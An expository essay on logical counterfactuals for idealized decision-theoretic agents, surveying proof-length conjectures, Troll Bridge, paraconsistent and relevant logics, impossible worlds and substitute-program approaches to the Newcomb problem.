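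1. A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. (This is the added statement.)
2. PA is consistent. (If it weren't, action 1 would have paid 0.)
3. PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10. (The agent returns 1 only if its search finds this proof.)
4. PA proves A() = 1. (PA can check that the proof in line 3 exists and that the agent acts on it.)
5. PA does not prove A() = 1 → U() = 0. (From lines 3 and 4, PA proves U() = 10. If it also proved this conditional, it would prove U() = 0 and be inconsistent, contrary to line 2.)
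6. T is consistent. (T could be inconsistent only if PA refuted the added statement, and refuting it amounts to proving the conditional in line 5.)

T proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0", which is equivalent to proving A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA does not prove the rival conditional, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would find its proof, take action 1 and get 0. PA can't rule out this case, because it can't prove its own consistency. The conditional A() = 1 → U() = 0 therefore has a short proof while its rival has none, so the conjecture endorses a payoff of 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

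By the same reasoning, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA is inconsistent. The conjecture would then make the consistency of arithmetic depend on what one small program does. PA does not prove its own consistency, but that would justify at most being unsure whether action 1 yields 0 or 10. The conjecture implies that it certainly yields 0.

Eisenstat traces the problem to line 3, which infers from the action that the proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference is "causally backwards". It is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. He compares this with causal reasoning on a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To work out the effect of intervening on a variable, one first cuts the arrows leading into it, so that the change affects only what lies downstream.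 Logic has no agreed equivalent of this step.

One might object that the rival conditional, A() = 1 → U() = 10, has no proof in PA but a very short one in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". This looks like the kind of example Garrabrant wanted to exclude. Eisenstat also gives a version in which PA proves both conditionals. The agent in this version considers only proofs of up to n symbols, so PA can prove that the agent takes action 2 by simulating it, and the rival conditional then follows by explosion. This proof must be longer than n symbols, because the agent would take action 1 if it found a proof of the rival conditional within its limit. The length of the proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. This version answers the complaint that one of the proofs is missing, but the rival conditional still has a short proof in the stronger system, which raises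 the question of what happens if the consistency of PA is among the premises from the start.

### The revised conjecture

Patrick LaVictoire took this route in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. For a set of axioms S and a sentence φ, he defines the distance d(φ) as the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. He then assigns φ the value

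ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)),

which he interprets as the probability that φ holds in the counterfactual where S is true. If S proves φ in 10 lines and ¬φ only in 990, then ν(φ) = 990/1,000 = 0.99. If S proves only one of them, that one gets the value 1. The formula is useful mainly when S is inconsistent and so proves both.

In Eisenstat's example, S contains PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and A() = 1. These premises contradict each other, but deriving the contradiction takes a fairly long proof. A proof that U() = 10 needs only the source of U() and the two extra premises. Proving that U() = 0 requires showing that the agent's search fails, which as far as LaVictoire can see requires a proof of Gödel's second theorem. So 10 gets a value near 1 and 0 gets a value near 0. The revised conjecture is that, with strong enough axioms of this kind, the correct payoffs are always those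 with high values. He limits it to agents and worlds whose code depends only on what is provable, and to the judgements of an outsider.

The formula also has a limitation that he thinks may be an advantage. If S leads to a contradiction in n lines, then every sentence has a proof from S of roughly n lines or fewer, so no value can come very close to 0 or 1. This matches how a mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but little about what would follow from an obvious falsehood. It fits the history of set theory less well, because before Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

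LaVictoire later added a notice that Eisenstat had refuted the revised version as well. Eisenstat did not consider his counterexample deep, because it is easy to write down sentences that are hard to evaluate. For example, let X be a false claim about the result of an enormous calculation. Action 1 pays 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves X. Since X is false, action 1 would pay 0. But a short proof shows that A() = 1 implies that PA proves X, and if PA is consistent, X is then true and the payoff is 10. Proving that the payoff is 0 requires carrying out the calculation, so the value of "U() = 10" is close to 1.

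The agent's action cannot change the result of a calculation that has nothing to do with the agent, so we cannot defend the answer 10 by arguing that the agent would have taken action 1 only if X had been true. That argument again infers the cause from the action, as in Eisenstat's original example, and adding an axiom about consistency does not prevent this.

### Counterfactual Induction

The forum post *Counterfactual Induction* keeps the idea of measuring proofs and tries to turn it into a full system of probabilities. It builds on logical induction, an algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where traders profit from any pattern the prices don't yet reflect. Conditioning on a false sentence, the obvious way to suppose it true, can give distorted results in this system. The algorithm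 may learn early on that sentences of some type are false and price them extremely low, and traders can then distort the probabilities conditional on those sentences at almost no cost.

The post therefore gives each supposition its own set of values. People seem to do something similar. To judge how a shortage of lumber in Estonia would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and work out what follows, without dividing one probability by another.

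Let S be the set of suppositions. The first definition that the post tries is

V(φ) = (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S).

Adding φ to S can't lengthen the shortest proof of a contradiction, so the ratio is at most 1. It is low if φ and S quickly lead to a contradiction. If S is consistent and refutes φ, the denominator is infinite and the value is 0, as it should be. But when φ has nothing to do with S, adding either φ or ¬φ may not shorten the proof, so both get a value of 1. If S is consistent and doesn't refute φ, the definition divides infinity by infinity.

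The final version uses the ratio only as a ceiling. V can be any assignment of values that meets five conditions:

- V(φ) is no higher than the ratio. The denominator is now the shortest contradiction from S together with any one sentence that follows from S by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- Sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, given S, have the same value.
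- V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
- S itself has the value 1.
- V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ).

Under the last condition, the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens may be less than the sum of their probabilities, whereas ordinary probability requires the two to be equal. In the post's example, exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of about 1/2. No probability distribution can serve as the market's prices here, because the prices of the four single events would add up to 1, and a trader could buy one share in each for a total of $1 and hold shares worth about $2. The author also had trouble showing that the last condition is compatible with the other four, so the post doesn't establish that a suitable V always exists.

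Even if the system exists, it seems to inherit Eisenstat's problem. Suppose A() = 1 in the version with a limited search. Adding U() = 10 leads to a contradiction after a short proof, while deriving one from A() = 1 alone takes a proof longer than n. The upper bound on the value of U() = 10 is therefore close to 0. The post makes proof-length counterfactuals more precise, but it doesn't distinguish genuine consequences from inferences that run backwards.

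### Troll Bridge

Demski retells the difficulty as a story in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by wading, for a payoff of 0, or by taking a bridge, for +10. A troll under the bridge blows it up, giving the agent −10, if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the troll does this exactly when PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the best provable payoff, in a way that avoids the usual spurious proofs.

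The agent can reason about itself in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing brings −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing brings something better.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross. By explosion, it also proves that crossing brings +10. But PA can check that an agent with such a proof does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
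5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent wades through the stream.

Demski is bothered by this agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge, because the safety of crossing depends on the consistency of PA, which an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish.

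A second version, in which the agent weighs risks, is more damaging. The agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute. Its chicken rule is to take any action to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10 and it crosses anyway. Its expected payoff from crossing was −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get by staying off, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing brings −10.

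The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to risk it for a gain of 10, however unlikely it had thought an explosion beforehand. Making the agent cross in a tie doesn't help, because the troll can count that as a dumb reason too.

Experience doesn't solve the agent's problem. Demski considers an agent that plays repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to see what happens, while the troll also punishes random crossings. He says a version based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, then discover the proof and stop. He doesn't give the derivation for this case.

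### Whether the guard or deduction is at fault

Each of these proofs is valid, so the dispute is about whether an agent should use them to choose. A reader of *Troll Bridge* thinks it should, and restates the argument in ordinary language: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agrees that this is a fair summary and that the reasoning isn't obviously crazy. But he compares it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees that sacrificing their queen forces checkmate in four moves, then rejects the move, thinking that only poor players sacrifice their queens and that a poor player would botch the rest.

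The reader replies that a player with mere evidence of the checkmate may be right to distrust such a move. Demski concedes that if the player has an independent reason to think a move is a sign of poor play, it makes sense to expect further mistakes after it. He objects to a player who calls the move bad only because mistakes would follow, and expects mistakes only because the move is bad. He can see a case for the agent that acts only on proofs, which can never know that crossing is safe. But he thinks the agent that weighs risks has no independent reason to be certain of disaster. This seems right, because that agent's certainty comes entirely from an argument about what it would do if it were certain.

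Another reader suggests that the conditional is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that something has gone wrong with its reasoning, and should expect an explosion. The agent is asking what its action would cause, so it should ignore what the action would reveal about its own logic. Demski agrees. He thinks the agent treats its actions as observations, as evidential decision theory does. In a standard objection to that theory, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, much as the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is faulty.

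If this is right, the length of proofs was the wrong thing to measure. A limit on length can filter out conclusions that depend on a long refutation of A() = b, but an inference from an action to its cause can be as short as one from an action to its effect. The chicken rule doesn't remove such inferences either, and in the version with probabilities it gives the agent the very reason for crossing that the troll punishes. But Demski doesn't think theorists can simply drop the rule, because spurious proofs would return, and they are much more common than trolls.

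One proposed remedy is for the agent to stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. Demski objects that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. It would also need to know which thoughts to avoid, which he regards as a separate unsolved problem.

His own later answer, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is that an agent's estimate of what an action would bring shouldn't have to follow from what it can prove about the action. Suppose an agent expects +10 from crossing and would keep this estimate even if it proved that crossing brings −10. If it found such a proof, it would still cross, because crossing would still look best to it, and the troll would have no dumb reason to punish it. The payoff would be +10, so a proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, and the argument from Löb's theorem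 fails. If the logic is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so its estimate never conflicts with one.

Demski argues that if these estimates differ from the agent's ordinary conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. So he wants the two to agree in situations that really arise and to differ only in hypothetical ones, such as when the agent supposes it has proved that crossing is disastrous. He has not constructed a theory that guarantees this. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader objects that such an agent must be willing to ignore conclusive evidence. Demski accepts that the agent gives up the link between proof and expectation, and says that any solution seems to require something similar.

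## Using a logic in which contradictions do not prove everything

The chicken rule and the limit on proof length both keep explosion as a valid rule and try to stop the agent from reaching it. The alternative is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which explosion is not valid. Logicians have developed many such logics, usually for reasons unrelated to how agents choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, last revised April 2026) gives the example of Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an orbiting electron radiates no energy, even though the theory includes Maxwell's equations, which require it to radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction, so their reasoning arguably did not follow classical logic.

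Stuart Armstrong proposed using such a logic for agents like A() in a series of forum posts that began in 2012 with *Paraconsistency and relevance*. He lists the steps in the proof of explosion that a logician might reject. One could deny that "P or Q" follows from P, or that a proof may build on its own earlier results, though a proof system that forbade this would have little point. Armstrong instead rejects disjunctive syllogism, the rule that infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P". The derivation about the Newcomb program used this rule in its last step to rule out A() = 2 and conclude that U() = 7.

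### The Logic of Paradox

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979) shows how that step can fail. A sentence can be true, false or both, and the values of P and Q determine those of the sentences built from them:

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
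| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

A sentence holds if its value is "true" or "both". An argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises do.

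Let "A() = 2" be both true and false, and let "U() = 7" be only false. Then "A() = 2" holds, and the sixth row of the table shows that "A() = 2 or U() = 7" and "not A() = 2" hold too. These are the first three lines of the derivation. The fourth, "U() = 7", doesn't hold, so the contradiction doesn't prove it.

Unfortunately, the same row also invalidates modus ponens, the rule that infers Q from P and "P → Q". If P is both true and false and Q is only false, then P and P → Q hold but Q does not. An agent could therefore suppose A() = 2 and have a proof of A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, but be unable to conclude that the payoff is $1,000.

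Blocking explosion does not make the misleading conditionals any harder to prove. The arrow still means "not P, or Q", and the step from "not P" to "not P, or Q" remains valid. So A() = 2 → U() = 7 follows immediately from the fact that A() does not return 2. Armstrong also concludes in *Logic of paradox* that false statements still imply anything and that the problem for proof-based agents is unsolved.

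### Requiring a connection

Relevant logics address the second task. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed them from the idea that explosion is faulty because its premises need not be connected to its conclusion. These logics use a new arrow for which modus ponens is valid. If "P → Q" is a theorem of logic, P and Q must share at least one basic sentence. This rules out "(P and not P) → Q" as a theorem, because Q may share none with P.

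The logic must also drop the principle behind the misleading conditionals, "not P → (P → Q)". If it were a theorem, two uses of modus ponens would lead from "not P" and P to Q, so a contradiction would again prove everything. An agent that knows A() = 1 can therefore no longer infer A() = 2 → U() = 7 from that fact alone.

Armstrong's self-confirming sentence shows what this could achieve. It states that action 1 brings 5 and that any other action brings −200, much like the sentence that Q() proved to its agent. An agent that accepts it takes action 1, and with the classical arrow this is enough to make the second half true. With a relevant arrow, accepting the sentence would no longer be enough to make it true, because the second half would need a derivation that leads from the other action to −200, and U() may provide none.

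Armstrong points out in *If you can't be right, at least be relevant* that sharing a basic sentence is only a necessary condition. Disjunctive syllogism, written as a conditional, meets that condition, so logicians define these systems by axioms. The system he presents, called dialectical logic, has thirteen kinds of axiom and two rules, modus ponens and a rule that turns "P → Q" into "not Q → not P". Unlike in classical logic, assuming P and proving Q isn't enough to conclude "P → Q", because the proof of Q may not have used P.

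The meaning of the new arrow is harder to explain. In the standard account, "P → Q" is true at a world a if, for all worlds b and c that stand in a certain three-way relation to a, either P is false at b or Q is true at c. Some of these worlds must be impossible. Armstrong calls this semantics bizarre but mentions an easier reading, in which a, b and c are bodies of information and the relation holds when c contains whatever a and b together yield.

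Relevant implication would probably not have helped with Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof lengths. The problem there was an inference from the agent's action back to the success of the proof search that caused it. The action and the search are relevant to each other, and relevance doesn't distinguish an action's causes from its effects. An agent needs that distinction to work out what its action would bring about.

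A reader of Armstrong's first post objected that nobody had explained why any particular paraconsistent logic was right for this problem, and that probability theory, not a new logic, had solved the problem of ordinary uncertainty. Armstrong also expected probabilities to work better, but offered the series in case it gave somebody an idea.

### The payoffs collapse

Suppose, all the same, that an agent has a paraconsistent logic with a working modus ponens. It knows from its source code that A() = 1, supposes that A() = 2, and keeps both. It can then reason as follows:

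1. A() = 1. (This is the fact.)
2. A() = 2. (This is the supposition.)
3. 1 = 2. (Both are equal to A().)
4. 2 = 3, 3 = 4, and so on. (Add 1 to both sides again and again.)
5. 1,000 = 1,000,000. (Follow the chain.)
6. 0 = 1. (Subtract 1 from both sides of line 3.)

Every number now equals every other, so all payoffs are equal and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. The derivation uses only the ordinary rules for equations, without negation or disjunctive syllogism, so a logic that keeps contradictions from proving everything does not block it.

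The payoffs come out equal however one numbers the actions, so the labels 1 and 2 don't cause the problem. The fact and the two genuine conditionals give U() = 1,000,000, and the supposition gives U() = 1,000. Since U() has only one value, it follows that 1,000,000 = 1,000.

Robert Meyer's consistency result for arithmetic in a non-classical logic does not cover the assumption "A() = 2". Meyer combined Peano's axioms with a relevant logic in a system called R#. As Meyer and Mortensen report in *Inconsistent models for relevant arithmetics*, he proved by elementary means that R# is absolutely consistent, which means that some sentence is not a theorem of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* concludes that no contradiction hidden in R# could affect a numerical calculation. (It adds that R# turned out not to contain all of classical PA, so an agent that used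 it would have fewer theorems to work with.) But the result concerns contradictions that might follow from the axioms, whereas "A() = 2" is assumed in addition to them and is itself a false result of a calculation.

Other arithmetics contain contradictions from the start and remain usable. Meyer's first example treats numbers as the same if they differ by a multiple of 2. Both "0 = 2" and "not 0 = 2" hold in it, but 0 = 1 does not. *Inconsistent mathematics* (2010) describes another family, in which all numbers from some n upwards are equal to n. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic still holds in these arithmetics, along with some falsehoods, and they don't prove 0 = 1 if n is greater than 0.

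The second family shows that the last line of the derivation can be avoided. If n is 1, the only numbers are 0 and a single number with the names 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then 1 = 2 holds, but 0 = 1 doesn't. Subtracting 1 from both sides is no longer valid because these arithmetics use a three-valued logic like Priest's, in which modus ponens fails.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics*, paraconsistent logics keep contradictions from leading inevitably to triviality, the condition of proving every sentence. Using one here saves the theory from triviality but doesn't help the agent, which needs the particular numbers in its problem to stay distinct. Lines 4 and 5 still follow, so $1,000 equals $1,000,000, and only $0 remains distinct from the other payoffs.

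To keep them apart, we have to drop some fact, which could be that a program returns only one value. If A() may return both 1 and 2, line 3 no longer follows. But then the two calls in U() might return different values, which again allows the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 that a perfect predictor rules out.

The more natural candidate to drop is A() = 1, but this fact follows from the source code of A() and the rules for running programs, so the agent must also drop something that implies it. It has to choose between a line of the code, a step of the run and an axiom of arithmetic, and no logic considered so far provides a rule for choosing.

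### Keeping the conflicting facts apart

Some paraconsistent methods do restrict which premises can be used together. In a system by Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor, a statement counts as a consequence if it follows classically from at least one of the largest consistent subsets of the premises. If the premises are the behaviour of U(), the fact A() = 1 and the supposition A() = 2, with ordinary arithmetic in the background, there are two largest consistent subsets that include the behaviour of U(). One contains the fact and gives $1,000,000, and the other contains the supposition and gives $1,000. An agent that considers only the subset with the supposition gets the right answer. However, this works only because A() = 1 is a separate premise. If the premises include the code of A() instead, there are many ways to restore consistency, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

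Bryson Brown and Graham Priest's "Chunk and Permeate" divides the premises into consistent groups and allows only certain conclusions to pass from one group to another. They used it to reconstruct the early calculus, in which mathematicians treated an infinitely small quantity d first as nonzero and then as zero. To find the derivative of x², one divides (x + d)² − x² by d in a group of premises where d is not zero, which gives 2x + d. This result passes to a group where d is zero and becomes 2x.

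In the Newcomb program, one could put U() and the supposition in one group and the code of A() in another, and let nothing about the output of A() pass between them. This gives $1,000 for taking both boxes. But if the result of the predictor's calculation can pass, box 2 is full and the payoff is $1,001,000, which is the causal decision theorist's answer. The rule about what may pass therefore determines the answer to the question on which the decision theories disagree, and a person has to write that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection to the technique, that anyone who believes the conclusion ought to believe all the premises together. That objection is weaker here because nobody believes the supposition.

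Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, apply classical rules by default and withdraw a step if it is found to depend on a contradiction. In *Adaptive logics*, the last post of his series, Armstrong suggests that this might be enough for UDT. The agent would reason classically from the unproblematic premises and use a relevant logic for those that conflict. This would limit the damage to the parts of the problem that involve A(). In Newcomb's problem, though, those parts include both the prediction and the act, which are what the agent wants to know about.

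### Premises that a proof uses up

Other logics restrict how often a proof may use a premise. The reason for this is a paradox that explosion plays no part in. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then U() = 7", and reason as follows:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then if C is true, U() = 7. (This is what C states.)
3. So U() = 7. (This follows from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens.)
4. Therefore, if C is true, U() = 7. (Lines 1 to 3 derived this from the supposition.)
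5. Line 4 is C itself, so C is true, and U() = 7.

This is Curry's paradox. It proves an arbitrary statement without using negation, so tolerating contradictions is not enough to block it. PA avoids the paradox because it cannot express "C is true" for its own sentences. But Weber and Cano-Jorge, in *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox* (2025), cite Priest's observation that Löb's theorem relies on essentially the same argument, with provability in place of truth. Löb's theorem led to the spurious proofs and the agent's refusal to cross the bridge, so a logic that only blocks explosion may still have these problems.

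The argument uses its supposition twice, once to get line 2 and once to get line 3. Contraction is the rule that permits this reuse, and a logic without it blocks the paradox. Such a logic is substructural, meaning that it restricts the general rules for handling premises rather than the meaning of "not" or "or".

Weber and Cano-Jorge argue for using a logic of this kind to reason about what programs do. They start from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that halts on its own code exactly when the first predicts that it won't. The second program would then halt on its own code if and only if it didn't. Ross Brady hoped to escape the contradiction by giving up the principle that every statement is either true or false. Weber and Cano-Jorge lay out the argument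 rule by rule and conclude that the remedy should also address structural rules such as contraction. They write about computability rather than choice, but an agent that reasons about the outputs of programs that contain it is also reasoning about what programs do.

Jessica Taylor has applied linear logic, a substructural logic, to the five-and-ten problem. In linear logic, a premise is like a resource that a proof normally has to use exactly once. Suppose a dollar buys either a candy bar or a gumball. From one dollar, you can prove that you get the candy bar, and you can prove that you get the gumball, but you can't prove that you get both, because the first purchase uses up the dollar. Choosing between two bills has the same structure. The situation before the choice can turn into one where the agent has $5, and it can turn into one where the agent has $10. Both statements are true of the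 environment, and neither requires supposing something false.

The forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* supports the formalism but questions whether it achieves much. It argues that spurious proofs arise only because theorists use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and that a system without this bug isn't hard to invent. That seems fair. Linear logic cleanly describes a menu from which one can take only one item, but this menu describes the environment without the agent. If the agent's source code is among the premises, only one of the two transitions takes place, and the question of what the other would have brought about is open again.

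### Worlds where impossible things hold

Most philosophers who work on counterpossibles analyze them using worlds rather than proofs. Since an impossible supposition holds in no possible world, Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the standard account. An impossible world can be just a set of sentences that could not all be true. "If P, then Q" is then true if Q holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where P holds.

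Impossible worlds explain why some counterpossibles sound false. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts the claim that if he had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician with the claim that if he had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger. The first seems true and the second false. If we allow impossible worlds, we can say that the worlds where he squares the circle and becomes famous are closer than those where he also eliminates world hunger.

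In one set of sentences about the Newcomb program, A() = 2, box 2 is empty and the payoff is $1,000. In another, A() = 2 and the payoff is $7. In a third, all numbers are equal. The account gives the right answer if the first set is the closest to the actual world. But in a fourth set, A() = 2 only where the agent acts, and the prediction and the contents of box 2 stay as they are. This set resembles the actual world in more respects than the first, and its payoff is $1,001,000. So similarity alone doesn't favour the functional reading over the causal one, and a theorist would have to build that preference into the ranking.

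Philosophers disagree about how to rank the worlds. Nolan proposed that every possible world should be closer than any impossible one. This matters if we suppose only that the agent's program, whichever it is, returns 2, because the closest worlds are then possible ones where the agent runs a different program.

Impossible worlds may also make the logic of counterfactuals too weak, because almost any principle seems to fail for some supposition. For example, "if P, then Q and R" should imply "if P, then Q", but the inference fails if P is the supposition that a conjunction can be true when its parts are false. An agent could perhaps accept this, since it never has to suppose anything so exotic, but it would still need rules that reliably hold for the suppositions it does make.

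### The view that all counterpossibles are true

David Lewis and Timothy Williamson reject this approach. They accept the standard account, on which every counterpossible is trivially true because there is no world in which its supposition holds and its conclusion fails. On this account, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger, and it is also true that if he had squared the circle, he would not have eliminated it.

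Defenders of this view must explain why the conditional about world hunger sounds false. Williamson attributes this to the rule of thumb that someone who accepts "if P, then Q" should reject "if P, then not Q", which works only when P is possible. Nina Emery and Christopher Hill suggest that such conditionals are true but misleading, because asserting one conveys something false that the sentence doesn't literally state.

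Opponents, among them Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley, hold that some counterpossibles are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised August 2025), critics complain that the explanations on offer are just-so stories that don't generalise, and Ruth Byrne published experiments on the question in 2024. Barbara Vetter and Boris Kment take middle positions. Vetter thinks counterpossibles can be false only when the "if" concerns what we know, as in "if the murderer wasn't Oswald, it was Jones". Kment accepts that some counterpossibles are false but holds that those with logically impossible suppositions are all trivially true.

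If Lewis and Williamson are right, an agent can't choose by looking for true counterpossibles, any more than it can by using the material conditional. But their claim is about what an English construction means, and someone who designs an agent can define a different relation between actions and payoffs for the agent to use. Whichever side is right, the designer still has to find a relation that connects taking both boxes with $1,000 and not with $7.

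### Changing one arithmetical fact

Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, who are interested in explanation, have tried to show how to change a single mathematical fact while holding others fixed. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and one explanation is that 13 is prime, so the insects rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. To test whether the mathematics makes a difference, the philosophers ask what would have happened if 13 had had the factors 2 and 6 as well as 1 and 13. They change this fact, keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can without a contradiction, and hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and years. A 13-year cycle would then coincide more often with 2-year and 6-year cycles, so the cicadas would not have evolved it.

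The example also shows that avoiding contradiction doesn't determine how many other facts to change. If 2 × 6 = 13 but 6 + 6 is still 12, multiplying 6 by 2 no longer gives the same result as adding 6 to itself. One can accept this or change addition too, which requires changing further facts.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek groups their proposal with others that extend causal models to facts that could not have been otherwise. Such a model of the Newcomb program would have an arrow from the code of A() to its output, and arrows from that output to the prediction and the act. Setting the output to 2 cuts the first arrow, as an intervention on a Bayesian network would, so both calls to A() return 2 and the payoff is $1,000.

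This avoids the collapse because the agent no longer keeps A() = 1. It also gives the supposition a direction, which the relevant logics lacked, because changing the output does not change the code. But somebody has to supply the arrows. Kocurek notes that researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from data, but none for discovering what depends on a mathematical fact. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which diagrams or rankings of worlds earn the most in typical situations, though he would prefer an account of how they ought to judge.

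### Probabilities on an impossible supposition

Functional decision theory needs probabilities as well as conditionals, and Wolfgang Schwarz has questioned whether probabilities can be coherent under an impossible supposition. In Kocurek's statement of the worry, we suppose "P and not P", which then has probability 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so P and "not P" each have probability 1 as well. But the axioms of probability also require the probability of "not P" to be 1 minus the probability of P, which would make it 0.

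If the supposition A() = 2 led the agent to give probability 1 to both "box 2 is full" and "box 2 is not full", it would value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than any outcome of the problem pays.

Kocurek answers that the argument uses "not" in two senses. One belongs to the language the agent thinks in, and it may behave strangely under a strange supposition. The theorist uses the other, which stays classical, to state the axioms of probability. He illustrates the difference with an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept that every statement is either true or false. The intuitionist may be less than certain of "P or not P" in their own sense of the words. A theorist describing the intuitionist's beliefs can still say, in classical terms, that the probability that P holds and the probability that P fails to hold add up to 1.

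The same separation works for a contradiction. When the agent supposes "P and not P", that sentence has probability 1 in the agent's sense, while "P holds and P does not hold" has probability 0 in the theorist's sense. The axioms apply only to the theorist's sense, so they aren't violated. This seems to be a complete reply to the charge of incoherence. It doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should have, since an assignment that gives probability 1 to a payoff of $7 would also satisfy the axioms.

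Here Kocurek relies on a view he developed with Ethan Jerzak, that an impossible supposition changes what some of its words mean. To evaluate "if P, then Q", we look for combinations of a world and an interpretation that make P true, and check whether they also make Q true. This method doesn't need impossible worlds, and Kocurek and Jerzak proved that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, it yields the same logic as the method that uses them. It also offers some explanation of how people could know such conditionals, because they are used to considering what a sentence would mean if its words meant something else.

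Kocurek concedes that this isn't a full theory. There are vastly many interpretations, only a few are reasonable, and context decides which. In the Newcomb program, the payoff depends on which interpretation is chosen. One way to make "A() = 2" true is to let the numeral "2" stand for the number one. The agent still takes only box 2 and receives $1,000,000, so the supposition changes nothing. Another way is to keep the numerals' usual meanings and let "A()" stand for a different program that returns 2. If "A()" stands for that program at both calls, the prediction is that both boxes will be taken, so box 2 is empty and the payoff is $1,000. The supposition then creates no contradiction, so it doesn't require a special logic.

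## Replacing the function with a different one

The raw counterfactual approach also avoids the contradiction by using a different program, but it replaces the program rather than changing what the name "A" refers to. "A() = 1" stays true throughout. The theorist describes a second world that contains another program and works out what happens there.

### The procedure in four steps

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* gives only an outline of the approach. Spelled out as a way to find what option b would bring, it has four steps:

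1. Describe the world as a model with f in it.
2. Choose a substitute function f′ such that f′(x) = b.
3. Put f′ wherever f was.
4. Run the altered model and read off the payoff.

The third step applies everywhere f runs because, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts it, all instances of a function vary together under the supposition.

In the Newcomb program, the model is the source of U(). Suppose again that A() returns 1. To find out what taking both boxes would bring, one can substitute a program that does nothing except return 2:

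```
def A′():
    return 2

def U′():
    box1 = 1000
    if A′() == 1:
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0

    if A′() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

A′() doesn't return 1 at the first call, so box 2 is empty. It doesn't return 1 at the second call either, so U′() returns 1,000 + 0 = 1,000. To evaluate taking only box 2, the theorist can leave A() in place, and U() returns 1,000,000.

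The theorist now has four facts: A() = 1, U() = 1,000,000, A′() = 2 and U′() = 1,000. They describe four different programs and are all true, so they can't contradict each other. The earlier derivation of a $7 payoff relied on the contradiction between the supposition that A() = 2 and the fact that A() = 1. Deriving U′() = 7 in the same way would require "A′() ≠ 2", which is false. A deterministic program that halts also has exactly one output, so each option gets exactly one payoff.

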